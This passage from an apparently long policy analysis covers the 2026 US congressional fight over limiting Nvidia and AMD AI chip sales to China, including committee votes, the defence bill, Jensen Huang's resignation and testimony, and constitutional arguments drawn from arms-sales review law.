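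Reporters can trace election campaigns' payments to influencers more easily than payments for posts about legislation. The *Times* confirmed many payments to influencers by searching campaign finance reports, where candidates must list their spending. A company that pays for posts about legislation does not file those reports, so Johnston had little to examine except the posts.

### Did the posts affect the bill?

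The posts may have helped the bill. On the day of the committee vote, Reuters reported that, according to one source, the bill's chances of passing had improved after the "coordinated media campaign" against it.

That is weak evidence, because Reuters did not name the source or say which side the person was on, and a supporter of the bill would have had a reason to portray the attacks as a failure. Reuters also did not explain how the posts had changed anyone's mind, or whether the source meant the bill's chances in committee or of becoming law.

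The idea is still plausible. Republicans on the committee knew that Mast had written the bill, and may have resented being told that Democrats had fooled them. The posts also brought a little-known bill to national attention, especially after Sacks shared one of them, and gave Mast a chance to present himself as standing up to a powerful company.

The committee approved the bill that day by 42 votes to 2, so the posts clearly did not turn many members against it. But the large majority does not prove that the posts backfired, because many Republicans had already cosponsored the bill and Laura Loomer was unlikely to influence the Democrats who voted for it.

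## From the committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". Jensen Huang then resigned from Nvidia and returned 11 days later, in a scandal involving a customer under investigation over chips reaching China. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put a version of Mast's bill into the annual defence bill, where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier.

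### The committee vote

Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted no. Neither spoke at the meeting, according to Roll Call, so the only dissenter who gave reasons was Darrell Issa, who voted "present". He complained that Congress makes a poor regulator, but he still wanted some other kind of review and said he hoped members would revise the bill in consultation with the administration.

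All three were Republicans, so every Democrat who voted supported the bill. The restricted-chip category had won over Gregory Meeks, their senior member, who said it would stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years. Democrats would have preferred to ban H200 sales as well but settled for a review of them.

Some Republicans used the meeting to answer the previous week's posts on X. Bill Huizenga said that people were "literally being paid to go and hold these opinions". Axios reported that Warren Davidson blamed "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists", but cited no evidence from him for either part of the charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation had meanwhile sent Republican members a fact sheet for use against the bill's critics, arguing that the bill would help Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies.

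The committee also voted 47-0 for a bill by James Moylan, Guam's delegate, that would require an annual report on China's AI capabilities. Nearly all the members, from both parties, were willing to slow chip sales.

The bill next needed a vote by the full House. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, had much of the say over whether that vote would happen, and he had taken no position.

### Into the defence bill

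Jim Banks introduced the Senate version in April, with Elizabeth Warren among his cosponsors. Both sit on the Senate Banking Committee, where Warren is the senior Democrat.

In June Mast offered his text as an amendment to the House's defence bill. The following month Banks got his version into the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, as the Indiana radio station WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It went in beside two related measures:

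- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make companies track advanced AI chips after export, or monitor stocks of them, so that missing chips come to light.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment by foreign manufacturers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

The three measures deal with different ways for China to get computing power. Mast's bill governs sales that the US government has licensed, the Chip Security Act targets chips that leave the country legally and are then diverted to China, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to manufacture its own chips.

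The Chinese government objected to all three. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described their addition to the defence bill as an escalation of the technology rivalry. Beijing's protest is poor evidence that the country wanted the H200, because the package also threatened China's supply of chipmaking machines.

Attaching the measures to the defence bill greatly improved their chances of becoming law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one part of it has to sign or veto the whole bill. But the GAIN AI Act had also been part of a Senate defence bill, and negotiators removed it when they reconciled the House and Senate texts.

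Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat that success in September by lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). That month, the trade association ITI asked Congress to remove all three measures, and Anthropic left the association.

Trump also met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that month. Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. She also appeared with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Andy Kim of New Jersey at a news conference about the meeting on 23 September, as shown in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Democrats feared that Trump would trade away chip controls in a deal with Xi, while Sacks's allies wanted to leave the controls to the president so that he would be free to bargain.

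By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), a comparison for the American Enterprise Institute. Opponents of the chip measures were still fighting them a month later. On 17 November, just after the chip industry's best-known advocate had lost his job, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) published an opinion article, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urging Congress to leave the measures out for the sake of the American chip industry.

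### Huang's resignation and return

In November, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an extramarital affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, Newsweek, 2026). Authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed had transferred chips to China (International Business Times, *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*, 2026).

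The investigation of Megaspeed connects the affair to export policy. The rules require a chipmaker to judge whether a buyer is likely to pass its products on to China. Critics asked whether Huang's relationship had affected how Nvidia judged Megaspeed.

Huang has admitted the affair but denied the other allegations. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset. He also said that the US government never gave him a "defensive" briefing, a warning to someone whom foreign spies may be targeting, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

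That last denial concerns what Huang believed. He did not vouch for Megaspeed, saying that recent reports had raised more questions about the company and that Nvidia was still investigating.

Huang resigned on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). The board had been considering whether to remove him. *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return* (Barua, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Harvey Jones, then said it had accepted the resignation unanimously and did not intend to bring him back.

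On 23 November the board reinstated him, again unanimously. In its announcement, which the software developer Michael Tsai reproduced in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang* (2026), the board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that his return posed no national security risk. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let the board speak to administration officials who could reassure it about his return.

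The board therefore relied on the administration's judgement about security while its own independent investigation was unfinished. It also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance. On 3 December a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Much of the early reporting was unreliable. Tsai complained of innuendo and poor sourcing, and noted that some sources had denied saying what reporters attributed to them. In late November he still found conflicting accounts of whether Alice Huang was a spy and whether Nvidia had broken any export rule.

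Congress acted before those questions were settled. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that many Republicans had signalled they would support tighter controls. Mast released the government's data on chip licences. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain.

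The scandal was a stronger argument for the Chip Security Act than for Mast's bill. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, it did so without telling the US government, so requiring BIS to notify Congress of proposed licences would not have caught it. The scandal helped Mast's bill mainly by weakening trust in Nvidia. Under the January rule, exporters give many of the assurances about supply and military use, and members of Congress now had more reason to want officials to give them instead.

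### Huang's testimony

Mast had challenged Huang to a public debate in January. On 1 December his committee and the House select committee on China questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. They interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day.

Huang appeared publicly on Thursday 3 December, the date given in the Senate Banking Committee's hearing notice, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. Exactly a year earlier, he had met the committee's Republicans in private, and Warren had said he should testify in public. According to The Next Web, he declined to appear at a hearing on AI in June 2026 and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead. Warren complained in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that he had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators.

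The December hearing lasted about three hours. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's Republican chairman, opened it by saying that companies were getting around export controls through smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and the remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Warren said the main questions "are not about who Mr. Huang slept with", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. She wanted to know how he had put national security at risk for profit, as she saw it, and why the government had let him. She also accused him of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China.

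Huang told Scott that he believed, "regretfully", that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He thought the smuggling happened after computer makers had bought Nvidia's chips and sold the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. In his written testimony, he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. That statement would still be true if Nvidia had unknowingly sold chips to a smuggler.

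Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power to customers who may have links to China's military. Huang said the renters were "not my customers" and that finding out who they were was a real problem. Sacks had argued in January that large AI computers are easy to inspect. That may be true of a machine in a known data centre, but an inspector who confirms that every chip is there still has to find out who is using it over the internet.

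During the hearing, Trump wrote that the government's investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he fails to appear on 17 December.

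### How far Nvidia's position changed

Banks, who had led the GAIN AI Act in the Senate, asked Huang about the bill. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang answered that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

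Banks plainly thought Huang had changed sides, but in his written testimony Huang endorsed none of the three measures in the defence bill. He said only that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply.

One of Huang's stated principles, that America should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, resembles the GAIN AI Act. But TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that he said almost the same thing in December 2025, the same week he argued against that act to Trump.

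By December 2026, Huang clearly supported tighter enforcement. Nvidia created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. It also developed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps identify and locate chips. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to adopt the software.

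This is close to what the Chip Security Act would require, so Nvidia had less reason than before to oppose it. Huang warned senators that not every customer or country would accept the software. A law would reduce that problem, since a customer could not avoid tracking by buying from AMD instead.

On sales to China, Huang had moved much less. He told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". Huang's proposal was roughly Sacks's policy, and it was more modest than his own position a year earlier, when he said Nvidia could not "degrade" the chips it offered Chinese buyers.

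Banks was not persuaded that anything had changed. After the hearing he said Huang had known that chips were going to China and "wants to sell more" (PBS News, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). Huang had testified that he now believed smuggling was taking place, but that does not mean he knew of it when Nvidia sold the chips.

Nvidia also had less to lose from the bill than in January. Faisal reports that the company had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. If those include chips like the H20, Mast's rules on covered chips could affect them.

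### Tim Scott's support and the White House

Scott backed the three measures on the morning of the hearing. Politico called it "a significant endorsement" and said it was the first time he had signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

His position mattered because export controls fall under his committee, and leaders negotiating a defence bill usually want the relevant chairman's consent when they add a measure. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

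The White House did not say whether it would accept the measures. Its spokesman, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" and that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". His statement fits a ban on Blackwell sales to China, which the administration was already refusing to allow, but it does not address the H200, where the bill would constrain Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in November that older chips needed no further restrictions, but he was not announcing a position on the defence bill.

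In 2025 the White House helped Nvidia get the GAIN AI Act removed. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the White House was making the same effort again, but the September lobbying was directed at the administration, and much of the bargaining over a defence bill happens in private.

### How the negotiated version compares with Mast's

Negotiators had not released their text by 4 December, so the comparison below relies on Faisal's account of it. The middle column describes the amendment Mast offered in June.

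| Subject | Mast's June amendment | Negotiated version, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips for China | BIS must refuse, with no end date | Banned for at least 18 months |
| H200-class chips for China | Notice to Congress 30 days before a licence, or 60 in summer | 30 days for Congress to block a licence |
| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | No licence needed | A clause aimed at this practice |
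| Existing licences | Cancelled | Not reported |
| New licences | Frozen until the administration sends Congress a strategy | Not reported |
| Weaker chips that go on sale after 1 January 2026 | BIS must refuse most of them | Not reported |
| Trusted American companies | Exempt from some licence requirements | Not reported |

The 18-month figure, like the "two-year ban" reported in January, may describe how long the bill's limits are locked rather than how long the ban lasts. If so, the ban would continue after 18 months unless officials acted to loosen it.

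If the ban itself expires, the bill differs greatly from Mast's version. If Trump signed it on 31 December 2026 and the period began that day, the ban would end at the close of June 2028, almost seven months before he leaves office. He could then allow Blackwell sales without asking Congress. Blackwell would also be an old generation by then, so the administration could defend the sales with the argument it used for the H200.

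The 30-day review from Mast's bill appears to survive. It is not clear whether Congress would block a licence by joint resolution, as in Mast's text, or by an ordinary law, as in the Senate version. Trump could veto either one.

The clause on remote access goes further than Mast's bill, which did not require a licence for renting computing power over the internet. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, not the McCormick who voted against the bill in January, backed language to address such rentals. The clause's effect depends heavily on whom it makes responsible. Huang's answer to Kim suggests that a chipmaker often cannot identify the people who rent its chips, while the data centre's operator at least knows who is paying.

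No report mentions the freeze on new licences or the cancellation of old ones. Those provisions would have disrupted Nvidia's business most quickly in January, but they would matter less now that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s. If the rule for chips that go on sale after 1 January 2026 has been left out, that may matter more, because Nvidia could then design a new chip for China just under the limit.

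Negotiators softened at least one part of the package. An earlier draft would have barred ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would allow it with American permission.

Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures that weekend, at a defence conference in California. He said a survey showed that more than 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) gives slightly different figures. It reports that 64 per cent thought chip trade policy should prioritise denying China a military advantage, but when asked directly about strict limits on sales of the most advanced chips, 57 per cent were in favour and 36 per cent against.

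On 7 December Scott told Fox News that the three bills could go into the next legislation that Congress passes and the president signs, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, and Trump had not said he would sign it if it included the chip measures.

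## Who should decide: Congress or the president?

Critics of Mast's bill said it would take control of chip exports away from the president and give it to Congress. That is mostly wrong for chips like the H200, because a president could still allow their sale after a 30-day wait unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to stop him. The critics were right about Blackwell chips, because the bill would ban their sale to China and give the president no way to allow it. Congress very probably has the constitutional power to impose both rules, so the harder question is whether it should.

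### The constitutional argument

The objection starts from Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief and gives him the leading role in diplomacy. Ryan Fournier, one of the influencers who attacked the bill in January, put it most broadly in a post that Model Republic collected: "The Commander in Chief has ultimate authority on foreign affairs." A more careful version is that chip sales are part of a larger negotiation with China, and that a president will negotiate badly if Congress can reopen every licence he offers.

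Supporters of the bill reply that Article I gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and a sale by Nvidia to a Chinese cloud company is foreign commerce. Khawam explains that presidents license such sales under laws in which Congress delegated part of its authority because officials are better placed to make quick and detailed decisions. Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949, and each limited what the president could do.

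The commander-in-chief argument is weak. The clause puts the president in charge of the armed forces, and a private company's chip sales are not part of that command. If the chips' military uses were enough to bring their sale under the clause, it would also cover sales of fighter jets, yet Congress has had a formal role in arms sales since the 1970s.

The argument about diplomacy is stronger, but it is about good policy rather than legal authority. Trump can negotiate with Xi Jinping without asking Congress, but he can't deliver chips that a statute forbids BIS to license. Huang's view that the Commerce Department should handle export controls is also about policy, since Congress gave the department that job and can attach conditions to it.

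Even without Mast's bill, Congress could pass a law to block or change a chip sale at any time until delivery. It has the same power over arms sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). The bill's review procedure would therefore give Congress little new power to block a sale, but it would provide advance notice, BIS's reasons for approving the sale, and a month in which the chips could not ship.

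### Why the bill uses a joint resolution

Congress once had a much easier way to stop an arms sale. A 1974 law let it block one with a concurrent resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each chamber and did not go to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022) traces the end of that power to a Supreme Court case unrelated to weapons.

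Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born man with a British passport, had overstayed his American student visa. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, partly because being deported would have caused him extreme hardship. The law at the time let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without a debate, a recorded vote, or any involvement by the Senate or the president.

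In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the House had acted unconstitutionally when it voted to overrule the attorney general and require Chadha's deportation. Congress could otherwise have done this only by passing a law, which the Constitution requires both chambers to approve and present to the president for his signature or veto.

A concurrent resolution fails the test in *Chadha* because it bypasses the president. In 1986 Congress therefore changed the arms-sales law to require a joint resolution, which must pass both chambers and go to the president, and which has the force of law once enacted. Mast's bill also uses a joint resolution, so it avoids that problem.

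Khawam adds that no court has struck down the arms-sales version, but no joint resolution has ever blocked a sale and given the exporter a reason to sue. The reasoning in *Chadha* is better evidence that Mast's procedure is constitutional.

The 1986 change fixed the constitutional problem but made the review much weaker. Before *Chadha*, simple majorities in Congress could block an arms sale. Since then, a president willing to use his veto has been able to save a sale with the support of a little over a third of either chamber.

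### Could Hakeem Jeffries veto or approve a sale?

Several of the January posts warned that the bill would give power to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Eyal Yakoby wrote that if Democrats won the House, Jeffries would have "veto power over Trump's China strategy". Laura Loomer wrote that he "could greenlight sales of these chips to China" or delay Trump's efforts to stop them, according to a report in The Hill that the blog Spiegelstuff reposted. She described Trump as "aggressively blocking" China's access to the chips on the same day that his administration put into effect a rule opening the way for H200 sales. Mast replied that Loomer's claim "isn't a serious argument".

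Loomer's claim that Jeffries could approve sales is false. Under the text the House published in December, the only version available when she wrote, a joint resolution could prohibit an export but not authorise one. Congress would have no role in refusing an export, so Jeffries could not use the bill to reverse or delay a refusal.

If he became Speaker, the closest he could come to approving a sale would be to block a House vote on a resolution against it. But Trump's officials would already have approved that sale.

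The veto claim is also wrong, because no single member could block a licence. The table shows the votes needed if every member takes part.

| | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|
| To pass a resolution | 218 | 51 |
| To override the president's veto | 290 | 67 |
| To save the president's veto, in either chamber | 146 | 34 |
| Democratic seats after the November 2026 elections | 251 to 268 (projected) | At least 54 |

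Miller (2026) reports in *Balance of power latest* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override a veto, they would need the votes of 22 to 39 House Republicans and 11 to 13 Republican senators. These ranges are based on seat figures from CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) as of 5 November, when two Senate races were undecided.

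Democrats could pass a resolution through the House on their own, and perhaps through the Senate. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. The December text included a fast track that would have avoided this requirement by limiting debate, but Mast's June amendment left it out. If a resolution did pass, Trump would have to veto it publicly to save the sale. The veto would hurt him politically, but the sale would still go ahead.

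The elections matter more for who would receive the notices. The majority party normally chairs the committees, so Gregory Meeks is in line to lead House Foreign Affairs and Elizabeth Warren to lead Senate Banking. Both have pressed for tighter limits on chip sales. Loomer correctly predicted that Democrats would win the House, but their victory makes Congress more likely to resist chip sales to China.

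Trump's supporters worry, more reasonably, that Democrats would use the notices to obstruct him whatever the merits of a sale. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has promised to wrap Trump in "legislative razor wire". Hostile committees could demand documents and hold hearings about every licence. But they could not extend the wait, so an administration willing to put up with the criticism could still approve the sale.

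### The record on arms sales

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, but none has ultimately blocked a sale. Congress has made fewer serious attempts than that. The Congressional Research Service had counted 274 resolutions by May 2022, and senators introduced about 60 of those on a single day in September 1976. Of the 172 concurrent resolutions, only three got out of committee.

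Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when President Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and several hundred shoulder-fired Stingers. The Senate voted 73-22 and the House 356-62 to block the sale. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the Stingers from the sale the same day. The Senate's 66-34 vote to override him fell one vote short of two-thirds, and Saudi Arabia got the Sidewinders and Harpoons.

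At least seven senators who had voted against the original sale did not vote to override the veto. Reagan's concession probably persuaded some of them, and others may not have wanted to defeat a president so directly. Voting for a review procedure is easier than using it against a president of one's own party, so the 42-2 committee vote for Mast's bill is weak evidence that Republicans would override Trump on a particular licence.

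Reagan had also made concessions in 1981 to save a sale of AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. After the House voted 301-111 for a resolution to block the sale, he gave Congress written commitments about it, and the Senate rejected the resolution 52-48. A 1985 law required him to certify that those commitments had been met before he delivered the aircraft.

One joint resolution did become law, also in 1985, and led Reagan to postpone a major arms sale to Jordan. The Congressional Research Service does not count this as a blocked sale, but for a buyer that needs weapons soon, a long delay can matter almost as much as a refusal. Delay could matter even more for AI chips, which soon lose value as newer generations come out.

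Congress has had less success with Trump. In May 2019 his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared an emergency so that 22 arms transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could skip the waiting period. The Republican-controlled Senate passed resolutions against all 22. The House passed three of them, but Trump vetoed those and the Senate failed to override him.

### Informal holds

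Much of Congress's influence over arms sales comes from talks before the formal notice. The State Department tells the foreign affairs committees about a major sale in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before sending that notice. Committee staff can then ask for classified briefings and raise objections. If a committee's chair or its senior minority member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally does not send the notice until it has dealt with the objection.

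Officials can change or abandon a sale at this stage without anyone outside knowing. The long list of failed resolutions therefore understates Congress's influence, because it omits disputes that ended in private. Nobody can say how large that influence is, since sales that presidents never propose leave little public record.

Khawam argues that the practice has lasted because both branches benefit. The administration avoids public fights that could embarrass a friendly government and gives Congress less reason to pass stricter laws. Committees can affect a sale without winning a floor vote.

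But a hold has no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The members who objected could only seek a joint resolution, which Trump could veto.

### Would holds develop for chips?

Mast's bill doesn't mention informal holds, and a clause that made them binding might be unconstitutional. One House committee cannot make law, so it probably cannot overrule BIS either. Any system of holds for chips would therefore have to develop by custom.

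A hold could help in a case like the sale of 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. Suppose BIS told the committees about it privately, a month before the formal notice, and Meeks objected that the Defense Department had linked the buyer to China's military. BIS could cut the number of chips, require closer monitoring, find the buyer unsuitable, or show Meeks intelligence that addressed his concern. Without that conversation, members would have only the 30-day wait to study the application.

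Khawam doubts that such a custom would develop under Trump, because the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes its whole approach. The early history of arms sales supports his doubt. When the Defense Department promised Congress informal notice in February 1976, simple majorities in both chambers could still block a sale, so the department had a strong reason to find out about objections early. Under Mast's bill, BIS would have to worry only about a vote large enough to override a veto.

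BIS expected its January 2026 rule to bring about 100 extra applications a year, too many for Congress to debate seriously one by one. This gives some reason to expect cooperation, because Congress and the administration would both save time by privately separating routine sales from controversial ones. The new Democratic majorities could also refuse to pass other things the administration wants, so the administration would have a reason to listen even on sales where it was sure to win.

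Mast's bill is stricter than arms-sales law in one respect. Neither the December text nor the June amendment lets the president waive the waiting period for covered chips in an emergency. Trump therefore could not approve chip sales at once, as Pompeo did with arms sales in 2019. He could still ignore a hold, send the formal notice and issue the licence 30 days later.

Holds therefore seem more likely to develop under a later president who accepts a role for Congress. Until then, the review would mainly give members of Congress information and time to organise opposition. That could still discourage BIS from approving sales that would be hard to defend in public.

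### Which branch would make better decisions?

The Constitution allows either Congress or the president to decide, so the choice depends partly on which is likely to judge sales better. The executive branch has intelligence agencies and technical specialists. It can also act quickly and keep a negotiation secret, which may be difficult for a committee with dozens of members.

Congress acts more slowly than the president, which can help companies and allies that need to know what the rules will be. If the administration had needed to notify Congress before resuming H20 sales in 2025, it would have had to explain what had changed. Public notice also lets journalists and outside experts examine a sale before the chips ship.

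Peter St Onge, another influencer who opposed the bill, called Congress a place where "lobbyists make the rules". His complaint has some basis, since Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. But Huang also lobbied Trump in person before Trump approved the H200. Moving the decision to Congress would not remove Nvidia's influence. If Trump supported a sale, the company's lobbyists could protect it by persuading only 34 senators.

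A review that let BIS decide and Congress question the decision would use some of the strengths of both branches. The president would lose some speed and secrecy but would usually keep the final say.

### The ban on the most powerful chips

Mast's ban on restricted chips, by contrast, would take the decision away from the president entirely. BIS would have to refuse a sale of GB300s to China even if Trump and the Defense Department favoured it.

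Congress has forbidden or restricted particular exports before. Section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act bans weapons exports to countries the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism. In 1998 Congress used the annual defence bill to reclassify commercial satellites as defence articles, because it was worried about American technology reaching China. That moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

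The satellite law is a good precedent for using a defence bill to undo an administration's looser policy on high-tech exports. It is a weaker precedent for Mast's ban, because it changed which department issued the licences and did not forbid them all. Section 40 is closer, but it lets a president permit a sale if he notifies Congress and finds it "essential to the national security interests of the United States". Mast's bill would not let him waive its ban on selling Blackwell chips to Iran, even though section 40 alone would let him waive the ban on selling missiles there.

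The best argument for leaving out a waiver is that Congress cannot rely on presidents to use one sparingly. Pompeo's emergency declaration covered sales that majorities in both chambers opposed. Presidents of both parties have used the power. Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, invoked it five times between 2022 and 2024 for sales to Ukraine and Israel. Those countries were at war, so speed mattered, but it is hard to imagine similar urgency for sales of AI chips to China.

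A ban could also help a president in negotiations. If Chinese officials knew that Trump had no power to release Blackwell chips, they would have less reason to demand them in return for something else. But Trump might want to trade a limited number of chips for a concession that even Mast thought was worth more, and the ban would prevent him.

The main argument against the ban is that laws tend to outlast the reasons for them. Congress wrote the limit of 21,000 to fit the chips of 2026. In several years, a chip just above it may be ordinary, and China may be making better ones. Congress would have to find the time and the votes to change the law, and few members would want to explain why they had voted to sell China more powerful chips. Such a change can take a long time. Congress did not let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list until the defence act for 2013,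 some 14 years after the satellite law.

The agencies could eventually revise the bill's limits, but Khawam thinks the 24-month lock signals distrust because it would end just as Trump was leaving office. He sees a strong case for reviewing Blackwell chips the same way as the H200, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. The administration could then quietly withdraw a proposed sale if Congress objected. But he accepts that this would work only if the president treated Congress's role as legitimate, and that Mast and his colleagues probably could not assume Trump would.

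Adding a waiver like the one in section 40 would not settle the disagreement, because for people who distrust Trump's judgement on chips, it would defeat the purpose of the ban. He could find that a sale was essential to national security, and Congress would again need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop him.

An expiry date would guard better against an outdated law, because Congress would have to decide whether to renew the ban. But the 18-month ban that Faisal describes would expire while Trump is still president, which is awkward for Mast's side because Trump could veto a bill to extend it.

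## Does selling AI chips to China help or harm the United States?

The policy of selling H200s to China has not been fully tested, because most of the chips that the US government approved in 2026 apparently never arrived. The evidence supports Mast's claims that the approved sales were large compared with what China could make itself, and that American officials would struggle to check how Chinese buyers used the chips. Sacks was right that Huawei would gain if Nvidia was largely absent from the Chinese market. But he also expected American sales to hold Huawei back, and there is no sign yet that they did.

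### The licence records that Mast released

On 19 November 2026, a week after Huang resigned, Mast published records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to Chinese companies. The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps such records confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives them to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee on request, according to its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). The committee can publish them if secrecy would be against the national interest. Its members voted to do so that day, according to Inquisitr's roundup of the coverage, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

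Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee before Mast, had also released licence data. The committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* gives his figures as totals for the first three months of 2022. Mast's release named buyers and gave the number of chips for each.

Congress already had much of the information that Mast released to the public. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, said in July that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to the Reuters journalists Shepardson and Freifeld. BIS cited this as evidence of its "long track record of transparency with Congress".

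The records cover two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. They include sales to companies in China and to companies elsewhere with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. They do not cover smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent from foreign data centres.

### How many chips reached China

Supporters and critics of the sales have often cited the number of chips approved as if it were the number delivered, so the table lists each stage separately.

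| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | More than 3.4 million | By 11 May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Early November 2026 |
| Known to have reached buyers | About 10,000 H200s for each of several large internet companies | By November 2026 |

The first two figures come from Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press report. BIS approved about 26 percent of the chips the companies had requested, in 21 applications. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly".

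Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. Reuters reported in May that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s but that no chips had arrived. Kessler told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is roughly 80,000 chips, about 9 percent of the number BIS approved.

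The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with the others because, at the same assumed price, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia reported for the quarter. The figure comes from two unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. It may be too high, or Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold. Nvidia described its shipments under the H200 programme as "limited".

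### Who would have received them

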